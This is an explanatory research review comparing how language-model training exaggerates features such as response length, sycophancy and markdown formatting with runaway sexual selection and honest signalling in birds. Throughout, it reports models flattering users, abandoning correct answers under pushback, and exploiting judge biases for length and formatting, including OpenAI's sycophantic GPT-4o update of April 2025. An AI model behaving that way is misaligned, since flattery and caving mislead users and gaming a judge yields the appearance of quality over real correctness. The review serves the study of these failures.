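Even a reward for correctness can make reasoning longer than necessary. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes "length inertia" in a trillion-parameter model. On simple questions the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, its responses kept getting longer as training continued. When the researchers doubled the maximum length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average response length nearly doubled, but the reward rose only marginally. Because no judge's preference for length drove this exaggeration, it cannot be runaway in Fisher's sense.

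The training formula can also make responses longer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average. The original version divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that an equally bad answer of 100 tokens receives. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites this bias as a cause of longer responses, especially incorrect ones.

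Ye and colleagues used a version of GRPO that gives every token in the group equal weight, so this bias cannot explain their result. Mahmoud and colleagues used standard GRPO, so some of the growth they measured may come from the formula.

DPO has a different bias, in that training can reduce its loss more easily when the preferred answer is long. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes add up over a long answer. Raising each token's logarithm by 0.01 adds 1 to the total for a 100-token answer and 5 for a 500-token answer. Later methods correct for this by adjusting the loss for answer length.

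*AdaDPO* (2026) tested the influence of DPO's formula by comparing ordinary DPO with a version that balances the updates for preferred and rejected answers. The modified formula gave shorter answers in 12 of 16 combinations of settings and a higher length-controlled win rate in 13. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that DPO can exploit length without a separate reward model, so a faulty reward model is not the only possible cause. The preferences in the training pairs may still favour length.

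A comparison in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much the judge adds to response length. The researchers trained one model on pairs in which GPT-4o had chosen the better answer, and another on pairs in which the larger model's answer always counted as better. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average, which the researchers attribute to the judge's preference for length. If they are right, the judge has a substantial effect for one round of training, though less than half of what Yuan and colleagues' first round added.

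Length can also grow when the judge appears to give no extra credit for it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a frozen judge and checked the judge's scores against known answers on 25,600 samples per run. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and responses became longer without any rise in reward. If the judge had favored longer responses, its scores should have risen as the responses grew.

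## Growth in sycophancy under preference training

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because users are often right. Sycophancy takes several forms, and one can grow without the others. A model may drop a correct answer because the user objects, flatter the user by, for example, praising a poem more warmly when the user wrote it, or endorse a bad plan, such as ending a friendship over a trivial quarrel.

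Some studies find that preference training makes models more sycophantic, and others find little effect. In almost all of them, the judges were people or a fixed model, so the results can show growth in sycophancy but not runaway exaggeration.

### Early evidence

In 2022 Perez and colleagues had models answer questions about politics, philosophy and language research after a user had described their own views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that large models already sided with the user before any preference training, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in those without instruction training, but the later instruction-tuned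 models clearly agreed with users.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how crowdworkers and the fixed reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 judged responses to 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. These agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

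Stronger optimization against this reward model had mixed effects. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept, so a larger N means stronger selection. As N rose to 32, the selected answers agreed less often with users' wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their work became more biased. The starting models and prompts differed, but the same reward model evidently could either increase or reduce the repetition of users' mistakes. It also rewarded truthfulness, which can outweigh the reward for agreement.

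### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the training model, this corresponds to a larger b, the push towards agreeable answers, and a smaller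 c, the pull back.

The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests that guided releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Such trials use thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If users tend to approve of responses that agree with them, a trial based on their approval will favour agreement, so it would miss sycophancy for much the same reason as the new reward signal.

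In this episode, developers changed the standard of judgement once, by reweighting the reward, and the model's behaviour changed quickly in response. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the new behaviour then made users want still more agreement, so the episode does not show that the trait and the preference strengthened each other.

### When preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition under which sycophancy grows when the reward is fixed. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(τr), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The parameter τ, the inverse of the β in DPO, is how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

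Consider a prompt in which the user makes a false claim, and let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(τr) among agreeing answers, m₀ the average among correcting answers, and Z the average among all of them. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

This is the Price equation for a trait that an answer either has or lacks, with p(1 − p) as the variance. Unless the variance is zero, agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. For example, if 30% of answers agree, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, and τ is 1, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 41%.

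Average rewards can be misleading when training is strong. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Light training, with τ at 0.1, reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. With τ at 1, the few high-scoring answers dominate and agreement rises to 71%. Sycophancy can therefore fall at first and then climb steeply under a judge that never changes, so a late acceleration is weak evidence of runaway, as it is with length.

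The tilt in the reward can come from the people whose choices trained it. If the reward model can reproduce their choices exactly, it favours agreement on average when the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correction is positive. This average can be negative even when a majority prefers agreement in most pairs. For example, if people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is −0.09, and the reward slightly favours correction.

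Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who holds a misconception will tend to reward answers that agree with it. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs ratings do come from the people who wrote the prompts.

They tested the main prediction on questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with fixed, publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The overall effect of training should therefore depend on the mix of prompts, which might help explain why Sharma and colleagues' results were mixed.

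Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) come closest to recording how sycophancy grows during training, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a marking scheme for each value and another for its opposite. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps under each scheme, using a fixed judge to apply it.

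The table gives the percentage-point gap in inappropriate agreement between models trained to show a value and models trained to show its opposite.

| Training step | Average gap | Added per 100 steps since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | |
| 250 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 | 0.26 |

The gap grew at a roughly steady rate, as the model of training predicts for a fixed judge when little counteracts the trait. It was small, even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce an effect. Models trained for the values wrongly agreed in 39.9% of cases, compared with 37.9% for models trained with a neutral marking scheme. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

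Human judges differ as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three datasets of human choices, measuring how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured answers that validated them by 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that did not.

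### How much is there before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training, with separate benchmarks for giving way to the user on facts, siding with the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the OLMo 3 family, the largest rise in siding with users' opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

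Preference training may still have had an indirect influence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from models that had been through preference training. Fine-tuning on that data could have passed on those models' tendencies.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. They asked general-knowledge questions that the model could answer, objected to its correct answers in eleven ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one.

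| OLMo 3 7B, sycophancy score | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: giving way on maths and medicine | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Yang and colleagues: siding with opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Yang and colleagues: protecting self-image | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Blank and colleagues: giving way on general knowledge | 12% | 32% |

The first and last rows both measure giving way on facts, but one shows a rise of 3 points and the other 20. The estimated increase in sycophancy from preference training can depend heavily on the test.

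Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase in sycophancy to pairs that no judge had assessed, in which a fixed rule counted the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's answer always counted as better, the trained model's rate of giving way fell from 35% to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the result.

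The training pairs contained no example of a model caving in. Only 4% had more than one turn, and in the few where a user corrected a fact, both answers complied. DPO apparently learned a difference between the two teachers that was not visible in any single answer, so sycophancy can grow even when no judge prefers it. In self-judged training, one model writes both answers, so the ratio between the teachers is one and its logarithm is zero. That should remove this source of sycophancy and leave only the judge's own choices.

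Yao and colleagues help explain why the studies differ on when sycophancy starts. Before any post-training, all 13 open models they tested had learned to give weight to a claim in the question, and to give more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The models learned mostly in later training to abandon a stated answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This behavior was already common after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

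They also separate how strongly a suggestion pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 in log-odds, and the user's suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the wrong one, so the model switches. If training raises the lead to 5 and the shift to 4, the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion now has twice as much influence. A falling rate of wrong answers can therefore hide growing deference. In these families, post-training multiplied the typical lead by a factor of between two and twenty.

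### When the model judges itself

There is very little direct evidence on whether sycophancy grows when a model scores its own answers during training, and no published experiment appears to have measured it round by round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that self-rewarding loops strengthen a model's preference for its own outputs, but a model can favour its own style without favouring answers that agree with users.

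A model that has learned to defer to users might also give higher marks to answers that agree with them, because a judge reads the user's message along with the answers. Some reward models already behave this way. In *One Bias After Another*, reward models that had ranked the right answer first switched to a wrong one suggested by the user in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

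Post-training seems to strengthen such deference in some models but not others. Yao and colleagues measured how much more a model's answer shifted when a user favored an option than when the option was merely mentioned. In base models the difference was about one unit of log-odds. Post-training raised it to between two and four in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family. If post-training affects a model's judgments the same way it affects its answers, the coupling k would be positive in the first three families and near zero in Llama 3.1. These models were answering questions, though, and nobody has checked whether the scores they give other answers shifted in the same way.

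Comparisons of released models do not suggest runaway growth in sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that models' replies to the same 60 messages show no substantial trend over time towards more flattery or agreement. But developers have been trying to curb sycophancy, so this is weak evidence of what would happen in an uncorrected loop.

### Feedback through users

When a model is trained on users' ratings, the users are part of the judge, and their preferences can change too. A person who gets used to an agreeable chatbot may start to find frank answers cold and rate them lower. The model would then be trained on ratings that favour agreement more strongly. This resembles the exposure effect Ψ in crickets. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) makes a theoretical argument that repeated exposure could accustom users to affirmation.

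Experiments support the first step in this growth, that people like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, who either read an answer about an invented dispute or discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, were more willing to use it again, and were less willing to repair the conflict.

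If users who like flattery are more likely to return to a chatbot that flatters them, its ratings could shift toward flattery even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose half of the users like flattery, and 90% of them stay, compared with 80% of the others. The share who like flattery rises from 50% to about 53%, and their influence on the next round of training grows too.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic group felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They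 were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

Some of these results suggest that users' expectations shifted, but not at an increasing rate. Users' greater inclination to turn to the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted. Their ratings of mood and certainty after each session stayed flat or declined slightly. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This shows a strong initial preference, but it cannot show that exposure creates or strengthens it, because these people had not spent weeks with any of the chatbots.

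Ibrahim and colleagues kept the chatbots' instructions the same throughout, so they tested how people respond to sycophancy but not whether their responses change how sycophantic a chatbot becomes. To estimate the users' version of Ψ, researchers could give people chatbots with different levels of sycophancy for several weeks and then have everyone rate the same pairs of frank and agreeable answers. The sign of this Ψ is not obvious, because the human votes described earlier drifted towards harsher judgement, and people might tire of praise just as easily as they come to prefer it.

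A chatbot can also become more agreeable to one person without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average across 14 models. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A chatbot's answers may grow more sycophantic as it stores more about a user, even while its weights and judge stay the same.

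### Measuring and penalizing sycophancy

A program can count the characters in an answer, but scoring sycophancy requires judging whether the user deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. That is good agreement, but the 8% disagreement rate is larger than the effect of most of the training they studied. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of answers, but an error that becomes more common as the model's style changes would look like a change in sycophancy.

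Researchers also disagree about how to measure sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring it and notes that existing research does not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studies three proposed modes of sycophancy whose outputs look so alike that a classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time. Inside the model, the modes were perfectly separable from the fourteenth layer onwards. A single sycophancy score could easily combine a mode that is growing with one that is shrinking.

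A length penalty can apply to every answer, but a penalty on all agreement would also punish a model for confirming true claims. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts (1/τ)·ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each agreeing answer when that quantity is positive. In the example where agreement scored 0.5 more, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage. To apply the correction, developers would need to know which claims are false and detect agreement reliably, which is hard because users often imply their views without stating them. Training against an imperfect detector could also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

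Attempts to remove the bias from the judge or the data have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* identified a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement, and removed it. This cut an 8-billion-parameter model's sycophancy rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but raised another model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths questions. Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000 of the training pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy. This method had worked for other behaviours, but it had little effect on sycophancy because the signal was spread across the whole collection.

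## Are the exaggerated features arbitrary?

Besides length and agreement, judges might also exaggerate chatbots' tendency to use bulleted lists, bold type, a confident tone and stock words. Measuring the growth of these features does not explain why judges favour them over, say, short answers in plain prose. Biologists face the same problem in explaining why the males of one species have long tails as ornaments while those of another have a bright throat.

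Biologists have three main explanations for exaggerated ornaments. The ornament may be arbitrary: many others would have done as well, and this one was chosen by chance. It may be an honest signal, which males in good condition can sustain more easily than others. Or it may appeal to a bias that females had before the ornament evolved. These explanations lead to different predictions about separate populations of birds and about separate training runs.

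| | Do separate populations or runs exaggerate the same feature? | Does the feature go with quality? | Did the chooser favour it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | No | Not necessarily |
| Honest signal | Often | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Existing bias | Yes, if they share the bias | Not necessarily | Yes |

More than one explanation can apply to the same ornament. *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality* (Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones, 2022) models preferences for mates likely to produce attractive sons and healthy offspring, alongside a sensory bias.

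### Chance along the line of equilibria

On a stable line of equilibria, selection returns a displaced population to the line but not to the point it came from. Chance partly determines which birds breed, and the resulting genetic drift can move a population along the line. Two populations that start out identical may end up with different tails, with each population preferring its own kind.

Lande worked out how quickly this happens when each hen has a favourite tail length. After t generations, the variance in average tail length among separate populations is approximately

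H(1 − r²)t / [N(1 + c/b − B/G)²]

N is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that breed. The term in the inner brackets is the gap between the coupling B/G and the runaway threshold, 1 + c/b for this kind of preference. As the coupling approaches the threshold, the gap shrinks and the populations spread further apart. A coupling too weak to cause a runaway can therefore still magnify differences that arise by chance.

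Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, simulated this process in 10,000 pairs of populations for each of 324 combinations of settings. For the combination where G and H were 0.6, the genetic correlation r was 0.7, c/b was 0.1 and N was 1,000, the formula gives a variance of about 19 after 10,000 generations. By then, a typical population has moved from its starting point by 4.4 times the standard deviation among males within one population.

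To test whether drift could split a species, the researchers calculated how readily hens would accept cocks from the other population. Their index adds the two chances of success for encounters within a population and subtracts the two chances for mixed encounters. It runs from 0 to 2, and they counted anything above 1.6 as substantial isolation. A pair of populations scores 1.6 if every encounter within a population succeeds but only one in five mixed encounters does. The table gives the share of pairs above that level, with the other settings as before.

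| Effective population size | After 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.9% | 58.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 45.7% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 9.7% |

Other biologists had dismissed drift as too slow to separate species in this way. Uyeda and colleagues accept that drift may matter little in populations much larger than 5,000, but many vertebrates have effective population sizes of 500 to 1,000.

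Their genetic correlations, from 0.6 to 0.9, are higher than all four estimates that Roff and Fairbairn found. With a correlation of 0.2 in the same example, the formula gives a variance of about 7, and a typical population moves 2.7 standard deviations. Drift is then slower but could still produce visibly different ornaments.

Drift can produce arbitrary differences in ornaments between populations even when choosing a mate harms the chooser. This harm usually reduces the line of equilibria to a point, but Uyeda and colleagues argue that only an infinite population would settle exactly there. In their simulations with an effective population size of 1,000, drift scattered populations around the point. When the harm was very small, they spread far enough for their average ornaments to differ by nearly six standard deviations.

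### Prum's null model

The ornithologist Richard Prum argues that biologists should treat arbitrary coevolution as the null model, the explanation that stands until evidence rules it out. Prum (2013), in *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds*, calls it the simplest account because mate choice by itself creates the correlation between trait and preference. Honest-signal models also include natural selection on the preference. Modellers have often left coevolution out of these models to show that natural selection could work alone, but Prum sees no reason to think coevolution is absent in nature when a preference is useful. On this view, a female preference for an ornament does not show that the ornament indicates quality.

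Prum also cites the diversity of ornaments. If ornaments mainly indicated health, separate populations should tend to keep the same reliable indicators, so their ornaments should vary much less than arbitrary ornaments would.

Prum intends the argument to cover more than mating. He defines art as communication that has coevolved with its evaluation, through genes or culture. Mozart's music changed what audiences could imagine music to be, and those audiences influenced what later composers wrote. A bird reacts to an alarm call without first assessing its beauty, and Prum thinks this is why alarm calls are plainer than songs.

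This definition covers a generator and a judge that change together, but not a generator trained against a fixed judge. The case for a null model is also weaker for model training than for birds, because the coupling k may not be above zero. A fixed judge with a consistent bias can cause exaggeration without coupling, so it is the simpler starting assumption.

### Honest signals and the handicap dispute

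A signal is honest if its size reliably reflects the sender's quality. Such signals are puzzling because a male in poor condition would seem to gain by growing the same tail as a healthy one. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments are reliable because they are handicaps that lower a male's chance of survival and so test his quality.

In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model that many biologists took as proof of Zahavi's idea. The model requires that an extra bit of ornament harm a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Suppose a long tail brings a benefit of 5, but does 3 units of harm to a healthy cock and 7 to a sick one. Only the healthy cock gains by growing it, so hens can rely on it. If the tail did 3 units of harm to both, both would grow it and hens couldn't use it to tell them apart. The economist Michael Spence had earlier applied the same condition to education.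 Employers can use a degree to identify able people, even if students learn nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model does not support Zahavi at all. In the model, each male efficiently invests the amount that gives him the best return in his condition, whereas Zahavi claimed that signals evolve because they are wasteful. Penn and Számadó also cite later models in which honest signallers lose nothing by signalling. In an early one, by Magnus Enquist, two animals compete for a resource after each gives one of two effortless signals, "strong" or "weak". A weak animal that bluffs can scare off other weak ones but may find itself fighting a strong one. If weak animals would lose more from such fights than they would gain by bluffing, the signals stay honest. Penn and Számadó conclude that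 the handicap principle has neither theoretical nor empirical support.

In their reply, *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage and Henshaw (2022) agree that biologists should give up the word "handicap" and discuss what should replace it. Grafen's cost condition assumes that the benefits and costs of an ornament are added together, but mating success and survival multiply, because a male who attracts many mates but dies before breeding leaves no young. When they multiply, honesty requires that a high-quality male gain more fitness than a low-quality one from the same increase in ornament. It was unclear how often this would be true.

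In the balance model, each male divides a budget of resources between his ornament and his survival. Let x₁ be his mating success and x₂ his survival, with u₁ and u₂ the resources he spends on each. At the best division, one more unit raises either of them by the same percentage:

(dx₁/du₁)/x₁ = (dx₂/du₂)/x₂

If a richer male put all his extra resources into survival, each further unit would usually raise survival by a smaller percentage. He would do better to spend some of the extra on his ornament, so ornaments grow with the budget. In one of Fromhage and Henshaw's examples, a male with a budget of 1 does best to spend 0.43 on his ornament, and a male with a budget of 2 does best to spend 0.69. If mating success and survival were added instead of multiplied, both males would spend 0.36, and the ornament would not show which male had the larger budget.

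Honesty can fail in this model only if survival improves at an accelerating rate as males invest in it. High-quality males may then neglect their ornaments to live longer. Fromhage and Henshaw think such acceleration is unlikely for the chance of surviving to breed, which cannot exceed one, but possible for the length of an animal's breeding life. They also acknowledge real cases of dishonest signals that their model leaves out, such as hungry male sticklebacks that become more brightly coloured, apparently in a last effort to breed before they die.

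Evidence from the peacock's train, the best-known ornament, is mixed. According to *Darwin Versus Wallace*, one study linked longer trains to greater body mass and to one sign of a healthy immune system, but also to a weaker antibody response. The train does not seem to slow the bird down. The review also argues that researchers could count almost any relation between an ornament and health as support for the handicap hypothesis, because a burdensome ornament may itself damage health.

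The theory of honest signalling applies poorly to chatbots' answers. Bold type takes only a few tokens, so it is as easy to add to a wrong answer as to a right one. Under a word limit, words used for display would leave fewer for content. But marking schemes such as Yuan and colleagues' add up points for separate qualities, whereas honesty is likely in the balance model because it multiplies instead of adding.

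A judge could still keep a feature informative by punishing bluffs, as in Enquist's example. A confident tone would be informative if the judge checked the facts and penalized confident errors more than hesitant ones. References also need checking, because inventing a fake one doesn't take the knowledge needed to supply a real one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and language-model judges, so neither seems to check enough.

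### A preference that came first

Females may also prefer an ornament because of how their senses already work. If a fish finds food by looking for orange objects, a male with an orange spot might attract females from the start, even if he is no healthier than other males and there was no earlier link between the spot and a taste for it. *Darwin Versus Wallace* notes that females of many species seem drawn to larger, brighter and more novel displays, and that a Fisherian runaway could amplify such a bias.

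This explanation assumes that selection on the senses for one purpose carries over to mate choice. Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, tested this by selecting on the foraging preferences of simulated neural networks and observing their mating preferences. The mating preferences responded, but only slightly and inconsistently. Selection on foraging could affect the starting level of mating preferences, but it did not constrain how the two evolved together afterwards. An existing bias may therefore explain the start of an ornament better than its later exaggeration.

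That limitation matters less for self-judged training, which lasts only a few rounds. Before a model first judges its own answers, it has learned from huge amounts of text and usually from instruction data, so it is bound to have some preferences about style. Two or three rounds may not be enough to move it far from them.

### Why ornaments usually grow

In Lande's model, runaway selection is as likely to shorten tails as to lengthen them. Real ornaments are more often enlarged than reduced. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* (Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski, 2013) reviewed 148 articles on mate preferences in 97 species. In 40 of these species, females chose mates by the size or shape of a body part, and in 34 of those 40 they clearly preferred the exaggerated form.

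Part of the reason is that many ornaments start from nothing, so they cannot shrink. If an animal survives best without any courtship dancing, mate choice can only increase the dancing. But wings, fins and tails would exist without mate choice and could become smaller, so the researchers modelled three possible differences between large and small ornaments.

Tazzyman and colleagues first assumed that preferring small ornaments harms females more than preferring large ones. This changed only how fast a population lost the preference after reaching the balance between choice and survival, and did not stop small ornaments from evolving. Next they assumed that small ornaments harm males more than large ones do. Runaway could then occur only towards larger ornaments, but this required the strength of selection to fall between two values, and they saw no reason why it should do so across many species.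 Finally, they assumed that each extra unit of size affects females more as the ornament gets larger, perhaps because large ornaments are easier to see and compare from a distance. Runaway was then always possible towards larger ornaments and never towards smaller ones. They therefore favour this explanation, though nobody had established how the effect of real ornaments changes with size.

Lists, bold type and stock words are like courtship dances in that their amount can't fall below zero. Length is like a tail, which can grow or shrink. Answers do sometimes get shorter, and some reward models favour short ones. Visibility from a distance, which could favour longer tails, has no clear counterpart here because a judge processes every token of both answers. The usual growth in length therefore needs another explanation, such as a bias in the judges.

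### Styles that judges favour

The clearest recent measurements concern formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five language models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code that produces headings, lists and bold type. On a scale where zero means no preference and positive scores favour markdown, two Google models scored +0.76 and +0.72, Anthropic's Claude +0.68, Meta's Llama +0.40 and OpenAI's GPT-4o +0.10. For every model, the preference for markdown was much larger than the preference for longer answers.

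People seem to favor formatting less than the biased judges do. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four biased judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure has a sampling error of about nine percentage points, so the smallest gap, 16 points, could be chance, but the largest, 40 points, is too big for that.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives a different picture of how much people and models disagree about structure. The study used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and created pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, structure or jargon. Reward models departed from human preferences least on structure, by about 15%, and by more than 50% on jargon and vagueness. Language models acting as judges departed most on length and vagueness. Models' preference for lists may therefore come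 partly from people, whose choices are used to train most reward models, but their preference for jargon is much stronger than people's.

These results do not by themselves rule out honest signalling. A hen that uses tail length as a sign of health will still prefer a cock whose tail an experimenter has lengthened. Similarly, a judge may favour markdown because well-formatted answers in its training data were usually better. The signal is honest if the feature correlates with quality in the answers the generator actually writes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, training made medical answers longer but less factually correct, so length was a poor guide to accuracy there.

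Judges may prefer longer answers partly because they have difficulty assessing content. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and measured its influence on eight judges. The bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for much stronger models from MiniMax. The researchers treat this pattern as an association, not a demonstrated cause, because it comes from a single dataset. If it holds more widely, small models that judge themselves would begin training with a much stronger bias towards length than large ones.

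There is less evidence on confident tone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for twelve biases, including assertive wording, and finds that most have severe biases of many kinds. Even strong models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several. The preference for vague answers reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* may be related, since a vague answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong and so would be safer to state confidently.

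Stock vocabulary is the best candidate for an arbitrary feature, because many words could fill the same role and few of them make an answer more useful. Jargon is the closest feature measured here, but stock words can also be ordinary ones. Even a strange word choice is not necessarily due to chance. ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins looked arbitrary, but OpenAI traced them to a quirk of the reward.

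### Comparing laboratories and runs

Most of the evidence suggests that judges from different laboratories have similar preferences, which would be unexpected if chance decided which features grow. Judges from three companies strongly preferred markdown, and the five models in Żatuchin's analysis all favoured GPT-4's product descriptions. GPT-4o was nearly neutral about markdown, so the bias is not universal, but no judge in that comparison strongly favoured plain prose.

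A preference shared by models from different laboratories is better explained by an existing bias than by drift. But the laboratories are not fully independent, because they train on much of the same text and some fine-tune their models on other models' answers. Similarly, closely related species can share an ornament because they inherited it, and a biologist would not count each species as a separate origin. The shared bias may therefore have arisen only once or twice, perhaps by accident, and then spread through the data.

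Runs that differ only in their random seed avoid this problem, because they share a starting model and data. Such runs sometimes diverge, as in Zhou's experiment on maths answers and the July 2026 forecasting project. Chance clearly affects how much a feature changes, and sometimes in which direction. But both experiments tracked a feature chosen in advance, so they cannot show whether different runs would exaggerate different features, such as lists in one run and a favourite phrase in another.

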